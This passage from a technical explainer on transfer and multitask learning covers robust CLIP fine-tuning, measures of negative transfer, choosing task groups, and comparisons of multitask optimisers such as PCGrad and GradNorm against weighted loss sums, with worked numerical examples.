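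The gains varied widely. Networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 55.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. Networks trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe reached 36.8%, compared with 32.0%, but their accuracy on North America was lower, at 51.8% compared with 56.5%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features suited satellite images poorly.

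*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that training the output layer first only delays the distortion of features. In its experiments, the second stage distorted features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning and made test performance worse. These results seem to contradict Kumar and colleagues' measurements, but they concern small networks that have to learn new features. The output layer from the first stage can't fit such a task well, and the large remaining error causes the features to change in the second stage. The paper instead proposes using a smaller learning rate for the earlier layers than for the output layer throughout training.

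Developers still use the original recipe. *FACT* (2026), for example, describes a three-stage fine-tuning method whose first stage trains only a randomly initialised output layer.

### Averaging the weights

Another remedy leaves fine-tuning as it is and corrects the result afterwards. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced the method, called WiSE-FT. If $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters of zero-shot CLIP and $\theta_1$ for those of the fine-tuned network, the final parameters are

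$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

With the common choice of $\alpha = 0.5$, a parameter that fine-tuning moved from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.25. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the original.

Averaging the parameters of the zero-shot and fine-tuned networks works because the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high at every point on the straight line between the two sets of parameters.

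The method needs a starting network that can already do the task. CLIP can because its text encoder supplies an output layer. For networks without a text encoder, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) first trained an output layer on the frozen representation. It then fine-tuned the full network and averaged the result with the network from before full fine-tuning.

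*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compares several methods on a small version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet:

| Method | ImageNet | Average on new data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.4% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9% | 56.6% |
| Weight averaging | 70.2% | 58.1% |
| FLYP | 72.2% | 55.3% |
| TPGM | 74.1% | 57.6% |

Weight averaging gave the best accuracy on new data, but only 1.5 points more than ordinary fine-tuning, and it lost 4.7 points on ImageNet. TPGM, which limits how far each layer can move from its pretrained parameters, gained 1.0 point on new data and lost only 0.7 on ImageNet. FLYP doesn't need a random output layer because it continues CLIP's original matching loss during fine-tuning, yet it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both new data and ImageNet. This is another sign that random output layers aren't the only problem.

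In this test, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on new data by less than one point. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the usual loss as severe, and Kumar and colleagues' results for sketches support this for some tasks. The size of the loss depends on the task and how different the new data is. Fine-tuning doesn't usually remove all of CLIP's advantage. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet were less robust than zero-shot ones but still clearly more robust than networks trained only on ImageNet.

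Averaging helps only if the original network is already fairly accurate on the target data. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) applied averaging with $\alpha = 0.5$ to several fine-tuning methods. Averaging improved all of them on DomainNet, a collection of images of everyday objects in different styles that zero-shot CLIP already classifies well. On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, where zero-shot CLIP does poorly, averaging made the fine-tuned networks worse. A developer can therefore test zero-shot accuracy on a few labelled target images before deciding whether to average.

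Weight averaging remains a standard baseline for new methods. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), for instance, uses it as one baseline for a method that trains only the image encoder and matches the best existing results on ImageNet and its shifted versions. But many of these tests use CLIP models from 2021, so they provide little evidence about larger and newer networks.

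Developers of models that answer questions about images often avoid the problem by not fine-tuning the image encoder. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the mainstream approach, which is to freeze an encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP and train a language model together with a small component that connects the two. Freezing the encoder preserves its image representation exactly, including any gaps.

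## When learning one task helps or harms another

A frozen encoder's gaps matter most when the task changes. Suppose hospital A wants to detect collapsed lungs and has only 200 X-rays labelled for them. It could start from its pneumonia classifier or train a new network on the 200 images alone. Both options use images from the same hospital, so a difference in accuracy would come from the earlier task, not from a new domain. Researchers call the effect positive transfer if the pneumonia training improves accuracy on collapsed lungs, and negative transfer if it lowers accuracy.

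### Measuring transfer

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, proposed a measure that compares a training algorithm with itself. Let $A(S,T)$ be the model that algorithm $A$ produces from source data $S$ and target data $T$, let $A(\emptyset,T)$ be the model it produces from the target data alone, and let $R$ be the error on the target. The negative transfer gap is

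$$R\big(A(S,T)\big) - R\big(A(\emptyset,T)\big)$$

A gap above zero means the source data reduced accuracy. Suppose hospital A's network classifies 85% of test images correctly with the pneumonia training and 80% without it. The training lowers the error rate from 20% to 15%, so the gap is −5 points and transfer is positive. If a different, smaller network reached 88% after training on the 200 images alone, the hospital should use that one, but the pneumonia training would still have helped the first network.

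The gap also depends on how much labelled target data there is. A network trained only on the target can do little better than guess if it has no labels, so almost any source looks helpful. When target labels are plentiful, even a slightly different source can do harm, though Wang and colleagues add that more labels also help an algorithm work out which source data to ignore. A claim about transfer therefore needs to state the amount of labelled target data. Measuring the gap also requires labels, and *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) points out that nobody can calculate its second term in unsupervised adaptation.

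Whether learning one task helps or harms another can depend on the transfer method. In *Cross-Domain Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Target Apprentice* (2018), the task was to balance an upright pendulum by trial and error. The source and target pendulums were identical except that the control worked in the opposite direction. A learner that started from the source solution needed many more attempts than one that started from scratch. A second transfer method, given the same source, did better than both.

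### Baselines that make transfer look better

A comparison can also make pretraining seem to improve final accuracy when the network without it has not trained for long enough. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained networks to draw boxes around objects in photographs from the COCO dataset. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the right objects and placing the boxes accurately. After 180,000 training steps, a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 40.3 and one trained from scratch scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. The 3.5-point gap appeared at the earlier stopping point because the network trained from scratch had to use some of its steps to learn to recognise edges and textures, which the pretrained network could already do.

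The benefit was real when labelled photographs were scarce:

| Labelled photographs | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

For the smaller training sets, He and colleagues trained both networks with settings chosen for the pretrained one. When they tuned the settings separately for the network without pretraining, using 1,000 photographs, its score rose from 3.5 to 5.4. With both networks tuned, the gain from pretraining was 4.5 points instead of 6.4.

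These scores are for new photographs from the same dataset. *Pretraining boosts out-of-domain robustness for pose estimation* (2019) describes a similar experiment on locating body parts in images. With enough training data, networks trained from scratch for longer matched pretrained networks on familiar data, but extra training did not close the gap on data from a new domain. Whether pretraining improves accuracy can therefore depend on the test set.

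Weak baselines have also made pretrained networks for specialised data look better than they are. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compared genomics models, each pretrained on at least 3.2 billion DNA letters, with networks trained only on the target task. Over 18 tasks, the best pretrained model had an average score of 0.725, compared with 0.694 for a standard convolutional network. An automated search that adjusted the size and spacing of the convolutional network's filters for each task raised its average to 0.761.

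Xu and colleagues found similar results in satellite imaging and in forecasting. Their forecasting baseline predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones, a method about a century old. An earlier study had found that a related method performed poorly, but had let it use at most five past values. With up to 512, Xu and colleagues' baseline matched or beat every open-source pretrained forecaster they tested. These comparisons show that a developer in 2024 could often have done as well without pretraining. They don't measure any single model's transfer gap, because the models compared differ in design as well as in pretraining.

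### Information that a classifier discards

One reason that learning one task may not help with another is that training doesn't push a network to keep information its labels don't require. A photograph of a cat has the label "cat" wherever the cat is sitting. Suppose a classifier divides each photograph into a 7-by-7 grid, scores every square for cat-like features and averages the 49 scores. If one square scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is $1/49$ whichever square it is. That is enough to detect the cat, but a cat on the left and a cat on the right have the same representation. A new final layer trained on this average to report the cat's side will be right half the time, however many labelled examples it trains on.

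The 49 separate scores still contain the cat's position, so the developer could attach the new layers before the averaging step. *Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax et al., 2018) distinguishes between information that is present in a representation and information that is accessible, which a small network can learn to extract from few examples. The raw photograph contains all the information the new task needs, but little of it is accessible.

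The results on COCO fit this explanation. When He and colleagues counted a box as correct only if it closely overlapped the true one, the networks trained from scratch beat the pretrained ones by about a point. In locating the joints of human bodies, a network trained from scratch scored 65.6 without needing the longest training schedules, and a pretrained one scored 65.5. ImageNet's labels name objects but don't give their positions, so networks pretrained on it had little practice at locating objects exactly. But He and colleagues didn't check what the representations contained, and fine-tuning every layer can let a network learn what it lacks.

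### How shared features save data

Tasks can help each other when they need the same features. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, worked out how much data this can save. In their simplest case, each input is a list of $d$ numbers. Every task depends on the same $k$ features, each of which is a weighted sum of those numbers, and each task combines the features using its own $k$ weights. Learning has two steps:

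1. Use $T$ source tasks, with $n$ labelled examples each, to estimate the shared features and the source tasks' weights.
2. Keep the features fixed, and use $m$ labelled examples of the new task to estimate its weights.

The error on the new task, above what the best possible model would have, then scales as

$$\frac{dk}{nT} + \frac{k}{m}$$

The first term is the error from estimating the features, which means estimating $dk$ numbers from $nT$ examples. The second is the error from estimating the new task's $k$ weights from $m$ examples. A model that learns the new task alone must estimate $d$ weights from the same $m$ examples, so its error scales as $d/m$.

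Take $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $m = 200$:

| Training | Error from the features | Error from the new weights | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 source tasks | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 200 source tasks | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| New task alone | – | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The units are relative because the formula omits the noise level, constants and logarithms. The theorem also requires $n$ to be much larger than $d$, so the example illustrates the scaling and is not a guarantee.

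More target data reduces the advantage of sharing features. With 20 source tasks and 2,000 target examples, the formula gives 0.505 with shared features and 0.500 without them. This case is outside the theorem's range, but it shows how transfer can become negative, because the estimated features still contain errors that the second step can't correct.

### When the source tasks miss a feature

The formula holds only if the source tasks together cover all the features. Suppose the answer to the new task is the sum of two independent features with equal variance, an object's size and its position, and every source task depends on size alone. The source labels contain no information about how to compute position. Even with unlimited source data, a model restricted to the size feature can explain at most half of the variation in the new task's answers. Adding source tasks helps only if they depend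 on position. ImageNet's 1,000 classes, for example, amount to 1,000 tasks such as deciding whether an image shows a cat, but the class labels don't specify where the cat is.

Coverage can also be uneven. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, derived a more general formula in which the error scales as

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(H)+T\,C(F)}{nT}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(F)}{m}}$$

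Here $C(H)$ measures the complexity of the shared representation, and $C(F)$ measures the complexity of each task's own part. The number $\nu$ measures how well the source tasks cover the features. If a feature barely affects the source answers, $\nu$ is small. Halving $\nu$ doubles the first term.

The source data must cover the target's inputs as well as its task. In Du and colleagues' theorem, the source inputs must vary at least $c$ times as much as the target inputs in every direction, and the first term is divided by $c$. With 200 source tasks and $c = 0.1$, the total in the example rises from 0.10 to 0.55. A change of domain can therefore cancel the benefit of ten times as many source tasks.

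### Measuring transfer between vision tasks

Nobody can list the features that real tasks share, so Zamir and colleagues measured transfer directly. They collected 4 million photographs of indoor scenes and labeled each one for 26 tasks, such as finding edges, estimating depth and naming the type of room. Because every task used the same photographs, differences between domains could not explain the results.

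They trained one network per task on 120,000 photographs and froze its encoder. For each other task, they then trained a small network to produce the answer from the frozen representation, using at most 16,000 photographs. They measured gain as the share of test photographs on which the combined network beat one trained from scratch on the same small set. A second measure compared the combined network with one trained from scratch on all 120,000.

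Transfer from surface normals to depth worked better than the reverse. A depth map gives the distance to each point, and a surface normal is the direction in which a surface faces. The result is surprising because normals are easy to calculate from depth. However, a quantity that is easy to calculate from a network's finished output may be hard to extract from its representation.

Zamir and colleagues could use these measurements to choose sources and solve ten tasks nearly as well with about a third of the labelled data. Their ranking of sources also largely held on two other datasets, with rank correlations of 0.82 on ImageNet and 0.86 on Places, a collection of scenes. But the study required about 3,000 transfer networks and 47,886 hours of GPU time.

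*Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) offers a method that needs less computation. It compares the representations of already trained networks and predicts better transfer where they are more alike. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes this method as orders of magnitude faster. But a similarity score is the same in both directions, so by itself it can't predict an asymmetry like the one between depth and normals.

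### Good transfer did not predict good joint training

In transfer, one network finishes learning before the next begins, whereas in multitask learning one network learns all the tasks together, sharing parameters throughout. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) used the same photographs to test whether tasks that transfer well also train well together. They trained a network on every possible combination of five tasks: labelling the object at each pixel and predicting depth, surface normals, keypoints and edges.

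The table gives the change in performance for their smaller network, with negative figures meaning that joint training was worse. It compares the joint network first with separate networks that are each as large, and then with separate networks that together use as much computation.

| Tasks in the network | Against full-size networks | Against the same total computation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | −7.56% | −1.15% |
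| 3 | −7.23% | +4.23% |
| 4 | −10.69% | +4.86% |
| 5 | −19.00% | +0.34% |

Whether the five tasks harm each other therefore depends on the baseline. A robot builder with one small processor would care about the last column, while someone who wants the most accurate depth map and can dedicate a network to it would care about the middle column.

Depth and normals had the strongest transfer of the ten pairs, but training them together made performance 0.54% worse on average. The best pair for joint training was normals and edges, with a gain of 3.95%. Over all ten pairs, the correlation between transfer and the gain from joint training was −0.12. Ten pairs are too few to exclude a moderate correlation in either direction, but three further experiments with other networks, amounts of data or tasks gave −0.14, −0.24 and −0.15. If transfer predicted the gain from joint training well, at least one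 of these correlations should have been clearly positive.

A likely reason is that a frozen source network does not change when another task uses its representation, whereas tasks trained together compete for a limited number of parameters. Those tasks may also need to learn at different speeds and can pull shared parameters in opposite directions. Standley and colleagues add that Zamir and colleagues tested only the encoder's final representation, while joint training shares every layer of the encoder.

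The results of joint training also depended on the size of the network and the amount of training data. In a network about four times larger, pairs of tasks gained 13.5% on average instead of losing 1.15%, and how well a pair did in one network had almost no correlation with how well it did in the other. Cutting the training data to 5% reduced the larger network's average gain to 2.6%, although researchers often expect joint training to help most when data are scarce. Adding the task of predicting surface normals helped most consistently, improving the other task in 15 of 16 networks, but the surface-normal predictions themselves usually got worse.

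### Choosing groups of tasks

Because relationships between tasks shift in this way, Standley and colleagues propose choosing which tasks to group by experiment. They train a network for every combination of tasks, then search for the set of networks that covers all the tasks with the lowest total loss within a fixed compute budget. A network may include a task only because it helps the others, in which case the user ignores the network's output for that task.

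Five tasks can be grouped in 31 ways, counting each task alone. The researchers also included five half-size networks for single tasks. In the small-network experiment, the best groups outperformed five separate full-size networks with half as much computation.

The number of possible task combinations doubles with each extra task, so researchers tested two shortcuts for choosing which tasks to train together. The first stops training each network early and uses its score at that point. This cut training by about 95% but sometimes chose worse groups. The second trains networks only on single tasks and pairs, then averages the pair results to predict how larger groups will perform. For example, if depth has a loss of 0.2 when trained with normals and 0.4 when trained with edges, its predicted loss when trained with both is 0.3. This usually came close to the best grouping but cut training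 by only about 45%.

### A case of harm in metal alloys

Learning one task can harm another even when an expert would consider them related. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, Kang (2025) trained networks to predict three properties of an alloy from its composition: electrical resistivity, hardness, and whether it can form an amorphous solid (one without a crystal structure). Most of the alloys had a measurement for only one property.

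| Property | Alloys | Measure | Separate networks | Joint network |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Resistivity | 52,388 | $R^2$ | 0.897 | 0.844 |
| Hardness | 800 | $R^2$ | 0.832 | 0.694 |
| Amorphous | 840 | Sensitivity | 0.617 | 0.722 |
| Amorphous | 840 | ROC-AUC | 0.923 | 0.912 |

Kang presents the third row as a benefit of joint training, since the network missed fewer amorphous alloys. But the last row shows that it ranked the alloys no better than the separate network did, so lowering the separate network's decision threshold might have achieved much the same.

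Joint training harmed hardness predictions mostly because the data were imbalanced. With only 1,000 resistivity measurements in the joint training, $R^2$ for hardness was 0.830, almost the same as for the separate network. It rose to 0.866 with 5,000 measurements and fell to 0.668 with all 52,388. Whether 0.866 counts as positive transfer depends on the baseline, because a network trained on hardness alone reached 0.868 in another of Kang's experiments.

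Part of the harm also came from the training settings. Kang had multiplied the hardness loss by 65 to compensate for the imbalance, which made training unstable. With a multiplier of 10, joint training scored 0.874 for resistivity and 0.761 for hardness. A method that removes conflicting parts of the tasks' updates then raised the hardness score to 0.855 but somewhat lowered the resistivity score.

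Kang also argues that the two properties depend on composition through different mathematical forms, so a representation learned for one doesn't suit the other. The evidence for this is weaker, because learning resistivity first barely reduced accuracy on hardness, even though learning both at once reduced it a lot. When Kang trained a network on resistivity, froze it and fitted new layers for hardness, $R^2$ was 0.860, so the frozen representation still held most of the information needed to predict hardness.

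Kang also tried replacing hardness with thermal conductivity, calculated from resistivity by a physical formula. Although thermal conductivity and resistivity are very closely related, $R^2$ for resistivity was 0.874, compared with 0.897 when the network learned hardness alongside it. The calculated values gave the network no new measurements to learn from.

### Predicting which tasks will clash

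Similarity between tasks is still a useful first guide to whether learning one will help with another. *Mitigate Negative Transfer with Similarity Heuristic Lifelong Prompt Tuning* (2024) tested this guide on prompt tuning, which leaves a language model unchanged and trains a short list of numbers to add to its input. Starting from numbers learned on a similar task tended to help, while other pairs of tasks showed negative transfer. The paper also lists an unsuitable transfer algorithm as a cause of harm, which is consistent with the pendulum example.

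For joint training, a newer proposal measures whether a network is too small for its tasks. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, take two tasks from one family, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and two from another, $b_1$ and $b_2$. They train a separate network on each of the four pairs $(a_i, b_j)$ and score every answer as $+1$ if right and $-1$ if wrong. If $E_{ij}$ is the average product of the two scores in a pair, the measure is

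$$S = E_{11} + E_{12} + E_{21} - E_{22}$$

Suppose the answers to each task don't depend on which partner it trained with. If $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the scores on one input, the sum for that input is $A_1(B_1+B_2) + A_2(B_1-B_2)$. One bracket is always zero and the other is $2$ or $-2$, so $S$ must lie between $-2$ and $2$. This limit comes from Bell's theorem in physics. If $S$ falls outside it, the partner affected the answers.

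In a small test network with three hidden units, the four averages were 1.00, 0.91, 0.93 and 0.53, which gives $S = 2.31$. The network could fit three of the pairs well but not the fourth. With seven or more hidden units, it fitted all four, and $S$ was 2.00. Wu and colleagues report similar patterns in image networks and language models, with values above 2 more likely for dissimilar tasks. The improvement with more hidden units agrees with Standley and colleagues' finding that a larger network made joint training more beneficial.

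$S$ can fail to detect interference between tasks. With two hidden units, the averages were 1.00, 0.48, 0.47 and 0.22, so the tasks interfered even more, but $S$ was only 1.74. Computing $S$ also requires training on all four pairs. A developer who has done that could measure the harm directly by comparing each task's accuracy with the accuracy of a network trained on that task alone.

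## Training one model on many tasks

A developer who has chosen a group of tasks still has to decide which parameters they share and how much each task counts in training. The usual design has one encoder for all the tasks and a small output network, called a head, for each. At hospital A, one encoder could turn an X-ray into a representation, from which one head predicts pneumonia and another a collapsed lung. If $\theta$ stands for the shared parameters and $\phi_k$ for those of task $k$'s head, training minimises a weighted sum of the task losses:

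$$L = \sum_k w_k\,L_k(\theta,\phi_k)$$

Only task $k$'s loss changes $\phi_k$, but every task's loss changes $\theta$. Weighting the losses equally doesn't give the tasks equal influence, because the losses can differ in size. On Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, the loss for labelling each pixel is about ten times the loss for estimating depth.

### Why an extra task can help

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) treats the labels of related tasks as an inductive bias, something that leads training to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Caruana's earlier paper, *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time with Backpropagation* (1994), identifies five ways this can improve accuracy on new examples.

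One benefit of training on several tasks is data amplification. Suppose two tasks depend on the same feature, and the labels of each contain independent noise of the same size. Training on both gives the shared layers two noisy measurements of the feature per example, which reduces the noise about as much as doubling the number of examples. The clearer signal also helps the network learn which inputs the feature depends on. Caruana detected this by looking for connections to relevant inputs that grew stronger than connections to irrelevant ones.

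Another mechanism, eavesdropping, applies when a feature is hard to learn from one task's labels and easy to learn from another's. A label such as "collapsed lung" doesn't mark the edge of the lung. If hospital A also trained the model to trace the lung's outline, the shared layers would have to find that edge, and the collapsed-lung head could then use it.

### Three explanations of harm

Joint training can also cause negative transfer, which researchers usually attribute to the tasks' gradients or the size of the network. The gradient $g_k$ of task $k$'s loss points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so training moves the shared parameters the opposite way.

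| Explanation | What a developer would observe | What should reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks pull shared parameters in opposite directions | Gradients more than 90° apart during much of training | Removing the opposing parts of the gradients |
| One task's gradients are much larger | The task with small gradients barely improves | Raising that task's weight |
| The network is too small | No weights let every task fit its training data as well as a separate network would | Enlarging the network |

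Measuring gradients alone can't show which explanation is right. At the minimum of the weighted sum for two tasks, $w_1g_1 + w_2g_2 = 0$, so the two gradients are either both zero or exactly opposed. A network that is too small for both tasks will therefore end training with opposed gradients, whatever happened earlier. Changing one factor at a time gives better evidence. When Standley and colleagues used a network about four times larger, pairs of tasks that had lost accuracy on average gained it instead, which suggests that limited capacity had caused the loss.

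Under all three explanations, at least one task should end with a higher training loss than it would have if trained alone. If the joint network fits the training examples just as well as separate networks do and is worse only on new examples, something else must be the cause.

### Projecting away the conflict

PCGrad, the best-known method for opposed gradients, comes from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. It counts two gradients as conflicting if their dot product is negative. It then removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

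$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2$$

If tasks 1 and 2 have gradients $g_1 = (1,0)$ and $g_2 = (-1,1)$, the sum of the gradients is $d = (0,1)$. To a first approximation, a small step against $d$ lowers task $k$'s loss in proportion to $g_k\cdot d$. This is 0 for task 1 and 1 for task 2, so the step improves only task 2.

The dot product of the two gradients is −1, so PCGrad changes them to

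$$g_1' = (1,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1,1) = (0.5,\,0.5), \qquad g_2' = (-1,1) + (1,0) = (0,\,1)$$

The new sum is $(0.5, 1.5)$. Its dot product with $g_1$ is 0.5 and with $g_2$ is still 1, so both losses fall.

A weighted sum would give the same step, because $(0.5, 1.5) = 2g_1 + 1.5g_2$. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad's step can always be written as a weighted sum. PCGrad therefore amounts to choosing new task weights at every step, with some randomness when there are more than two tasks.

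Projection can also stop training too early. If $g_1 = (1,0)$ and $g_2 = (-2,0)$, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions and PCGrad reduces both to zero, although a step along their sum would still lower the total loss. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two tasks with convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad reaches either the minimum or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They expect the noise in small batches to prevent exact opposition in practice. With more than two tasks, PCGrad projects each gradient against the others in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that this random order matters for good results, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient isn't always right.

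Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to cause harm when they also differ greatly in size and the loss surface curves sharply. A step of ordinary length then helps the dominant task less, and hurts the other task more, than expected from the gradients. Conflict alone isn't harmful in their view, because the sum of the gradients still gives the correct direction for lowering the total loss when the step is very small.

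PCGrad's largest gains were in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. A model trained with PCGrad learned all ten tasks in one version and about 70% of the 50 tasks in another, while a model trained with ordinary joint training learned less than half in each. Separate networks eventually matched PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples for the ten tasks and 15 million more for the 50.

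### Balancing gradient sizes

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, address dominance by adjusting the task weights during training. GradNorm measures the length $G_k$ of each task's weighted gradient and moves the weights to bring $G_k$ towards the target

$$\bar{G}\,r_k^{\alpha}$$

Here $\bar{G}$ is the average length. The number $r_k$ is the fraction of task $k$'s starting loss that remains, divided by the average of that fraction across tasks, so it is above 1 for a task that is learning more slowly than average. The developer chooses $\alpha$.

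Suppose task A's unweighted gradient has length 10 and task B's has length 1. With $\alpha = 0$, both tasks have the same target, so weights that add up to 2 settle at about 0.18 for A and 1.82 for B. Suppose also that A's loss has fallen to 20% of its starting value and B's to 60%. The average is 40%, so $r$ is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. With $\alpha = 1$, B's target is three times A's, and the weights move to about 0.06 for A and 1.94 for B.

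GradNorm needs a separate gradient for every task. The survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) notes that developers can save time by computing these gradients for only some of the shared parameters. GradNorm doesn't change the gradients' directions, and it did worse than PCGrad when Yu and colleagues compared the two on robot tasks.

### Do special optimisers beat a weighted sum?

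Two studies from 2022 concluded that methods like these bring no consistent benefit, but each compared them with a different alternative. Kurin and colleagues weighted all tasks equally and added standard safeguards against overfitting, such as a penalty on large parameters. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, searched for good fixed weights. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, compared equal weights with 14 optimisers, including newer ones, on problems chosen to be harder.

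| Study | Problems | Tuning of the weighted sum | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurin and colleagues | Overlapping digits, 40 facial attributes (CelebA), two Cityscapes tasks, Meta-World | Equal weights; three penalty strengths on CelebA | Average accuracy or success rate; separate scores on Cityscapes |
| Xin and colleagues | Translation into two languages, overlapping digits, CelebA, two Cityscapes tasks | Nine weightings and six learning rates, or 54 models, per language pair | Trade-off between tasks; average error on CelebA |
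| Gama and Grassi | Overlapping digits, three Cityscapes tasks, 11 properties of molecules (QM9) | Equal weights, with 42, 12 and 3 settings respectively | Average change from separate networks |

Kurin and colleagues made ordinary joint training on Meta-World more stable, partly by putting the rewards for different tasks on a common scale. No optimiser then did significantly better than ordinary training. On the 50-task version, PCGrad took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for ordinary training. On CelebA, PCGrad was about 35 times slower than ordinary training per pass through the data, with no clear gain in accuracy.

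Xin and colleagues studied the full range of trade-offs between tasks. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model does better on one task without doing worse on another, and these models form the trade-off curve. For translation from English into French and Chinese, the special optimisers only produced models on the curve that training with fixed weights had already produced. For French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less data, fixed weights of about 30% and 70% gave better test results for both languages than any special optimiser.

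They also found that the extra computation was better used to make the network deeper. Quadrupling the translation network's depth slowed ordinary training to about 5.5 steps a second, still faster than the 4.8 steps a second of the original network with one of the optimisers. The deeper network improved the whole trade-off curve.

Poor tuning may account for many of the earlier claims. Published CelebA error rates range from 8.71% to 9.99% for an ordinary weighted sum and from 8.69% to 10.01% for PCGrad. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the two differed by only 0.12 percentage points. Their weighted sum had an error of 8.73% on validation images and 9.23% on test images, so a paper that reported validation error instead of test error would make the same method look half a point better.

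However, the translation comparison favoured fixed weights. It included 54 models with fixed weights per language pair, but only six for most optimisers, one at each learning rate. Avoiding a search over weights is one of the main reasons to use such an optimiser. Trying nine settings is manageable for two tasks, but 11 tasks have ten relative weights, and trying every combination of nine values for each would take about 3.5 billion training runs.

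Gama and Grassi's results fit this view. They also took the final weights from an optimiser and trained a new network with those weights fixed. The table shows the average change in performance relative to separate networks.

| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed weights from an optimiser | Best optimiser |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classify one digit and reconstruct another | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Three Cityscapes tasks | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
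| 11 properties of molecules | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Equal weights did much worse than the best optimiser on all three problems, but good fixed weights nearly matched it, so the optimisers were useful mainly for finding the weights. But copying those weights wasn't always reliable. On the molecules, weights from an optimiser run at its best learning rate gave results between about −50% and −95%, so Gama and Grassi used weights from another run.

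These results agree with Kurin and colleagues' on the easier problems. With only two Cityscapes tasks, Gama and Grassi also found little difference between equal weights and the optimiser they tested. A gap appeared when they added a third task and grew when they raised the number of object classes from 7 to 19. The molecule result is weaker evidence against equal weights, because Gama and Grassi guarded against overfitting there only by keeping the version of each network with the best validation score. Kurin and colleagues also recommend measures such as a penalty on large parameters. Even the best optimiser left the average error on the molecules about 1.5 times that of separate networks, so a developer with the resources for 11 networks should have trained them separately.

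Newer optimisers haven't ended the dispute. *CRLoMTL* (Agiza, Shaffee and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of them with a weighted sum on PASCAL-Context, which has four tasks for each photograph. The weighted sum, with weights from earlier work, improved on training a separate network for each task by 2.23% on average, and the ten optimisers did so by 1.47% to 2.51%. On NYUD-v2, a set of indoor scenes with two tasks, only two of nine optimisers beat the weighted sum.

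### Trade-offs that no fixed weights can reach

Minimizing a weighted sum of task losses can miss some Pareto-optimal models, whatever fixed weights are used. Suppose a small network can reach only three combinations of losses on two tasks: $(0,10)$, $(10,0)$ and $(6,6)$. The balanced model, $(6,6)$, is Pareto optimal because each of the others is worse on one task. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the weighted sums are $10(1-w)$, $10w$ and 6. At least one of the first two is always 5 or less, so no choice of $w$ selects the balanced model.

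Such gaps can't occur if the losses are convex functions of the parameters, but the losses of neural networks are not convex. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, studied networks with one shared layer and no nonlinear functions. When the layer has a single unit, fixed weights can reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off if reversing the signs of some tasks' answers can remove all negative correlations between the tasks' best predictions. Under mild assumptions, this condition is also necessary. It fails, for example, when the best predictions for task A rise with those for B, and those for B rise with those for C, but those for A fall as those for C rise. The condition quickly becomes less likely to hold as the number of tasks grows.

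Hu and colleagues tested this with models that used one shared unit to predict three torques of a robot arm. They fitted 100,000 of these models, each with random weights on the three task losses, and nearly all did well on only one or two of the tasks. MGDA, an optimiser that looks for a step that lowers every task's loss, found more balanced solutions.

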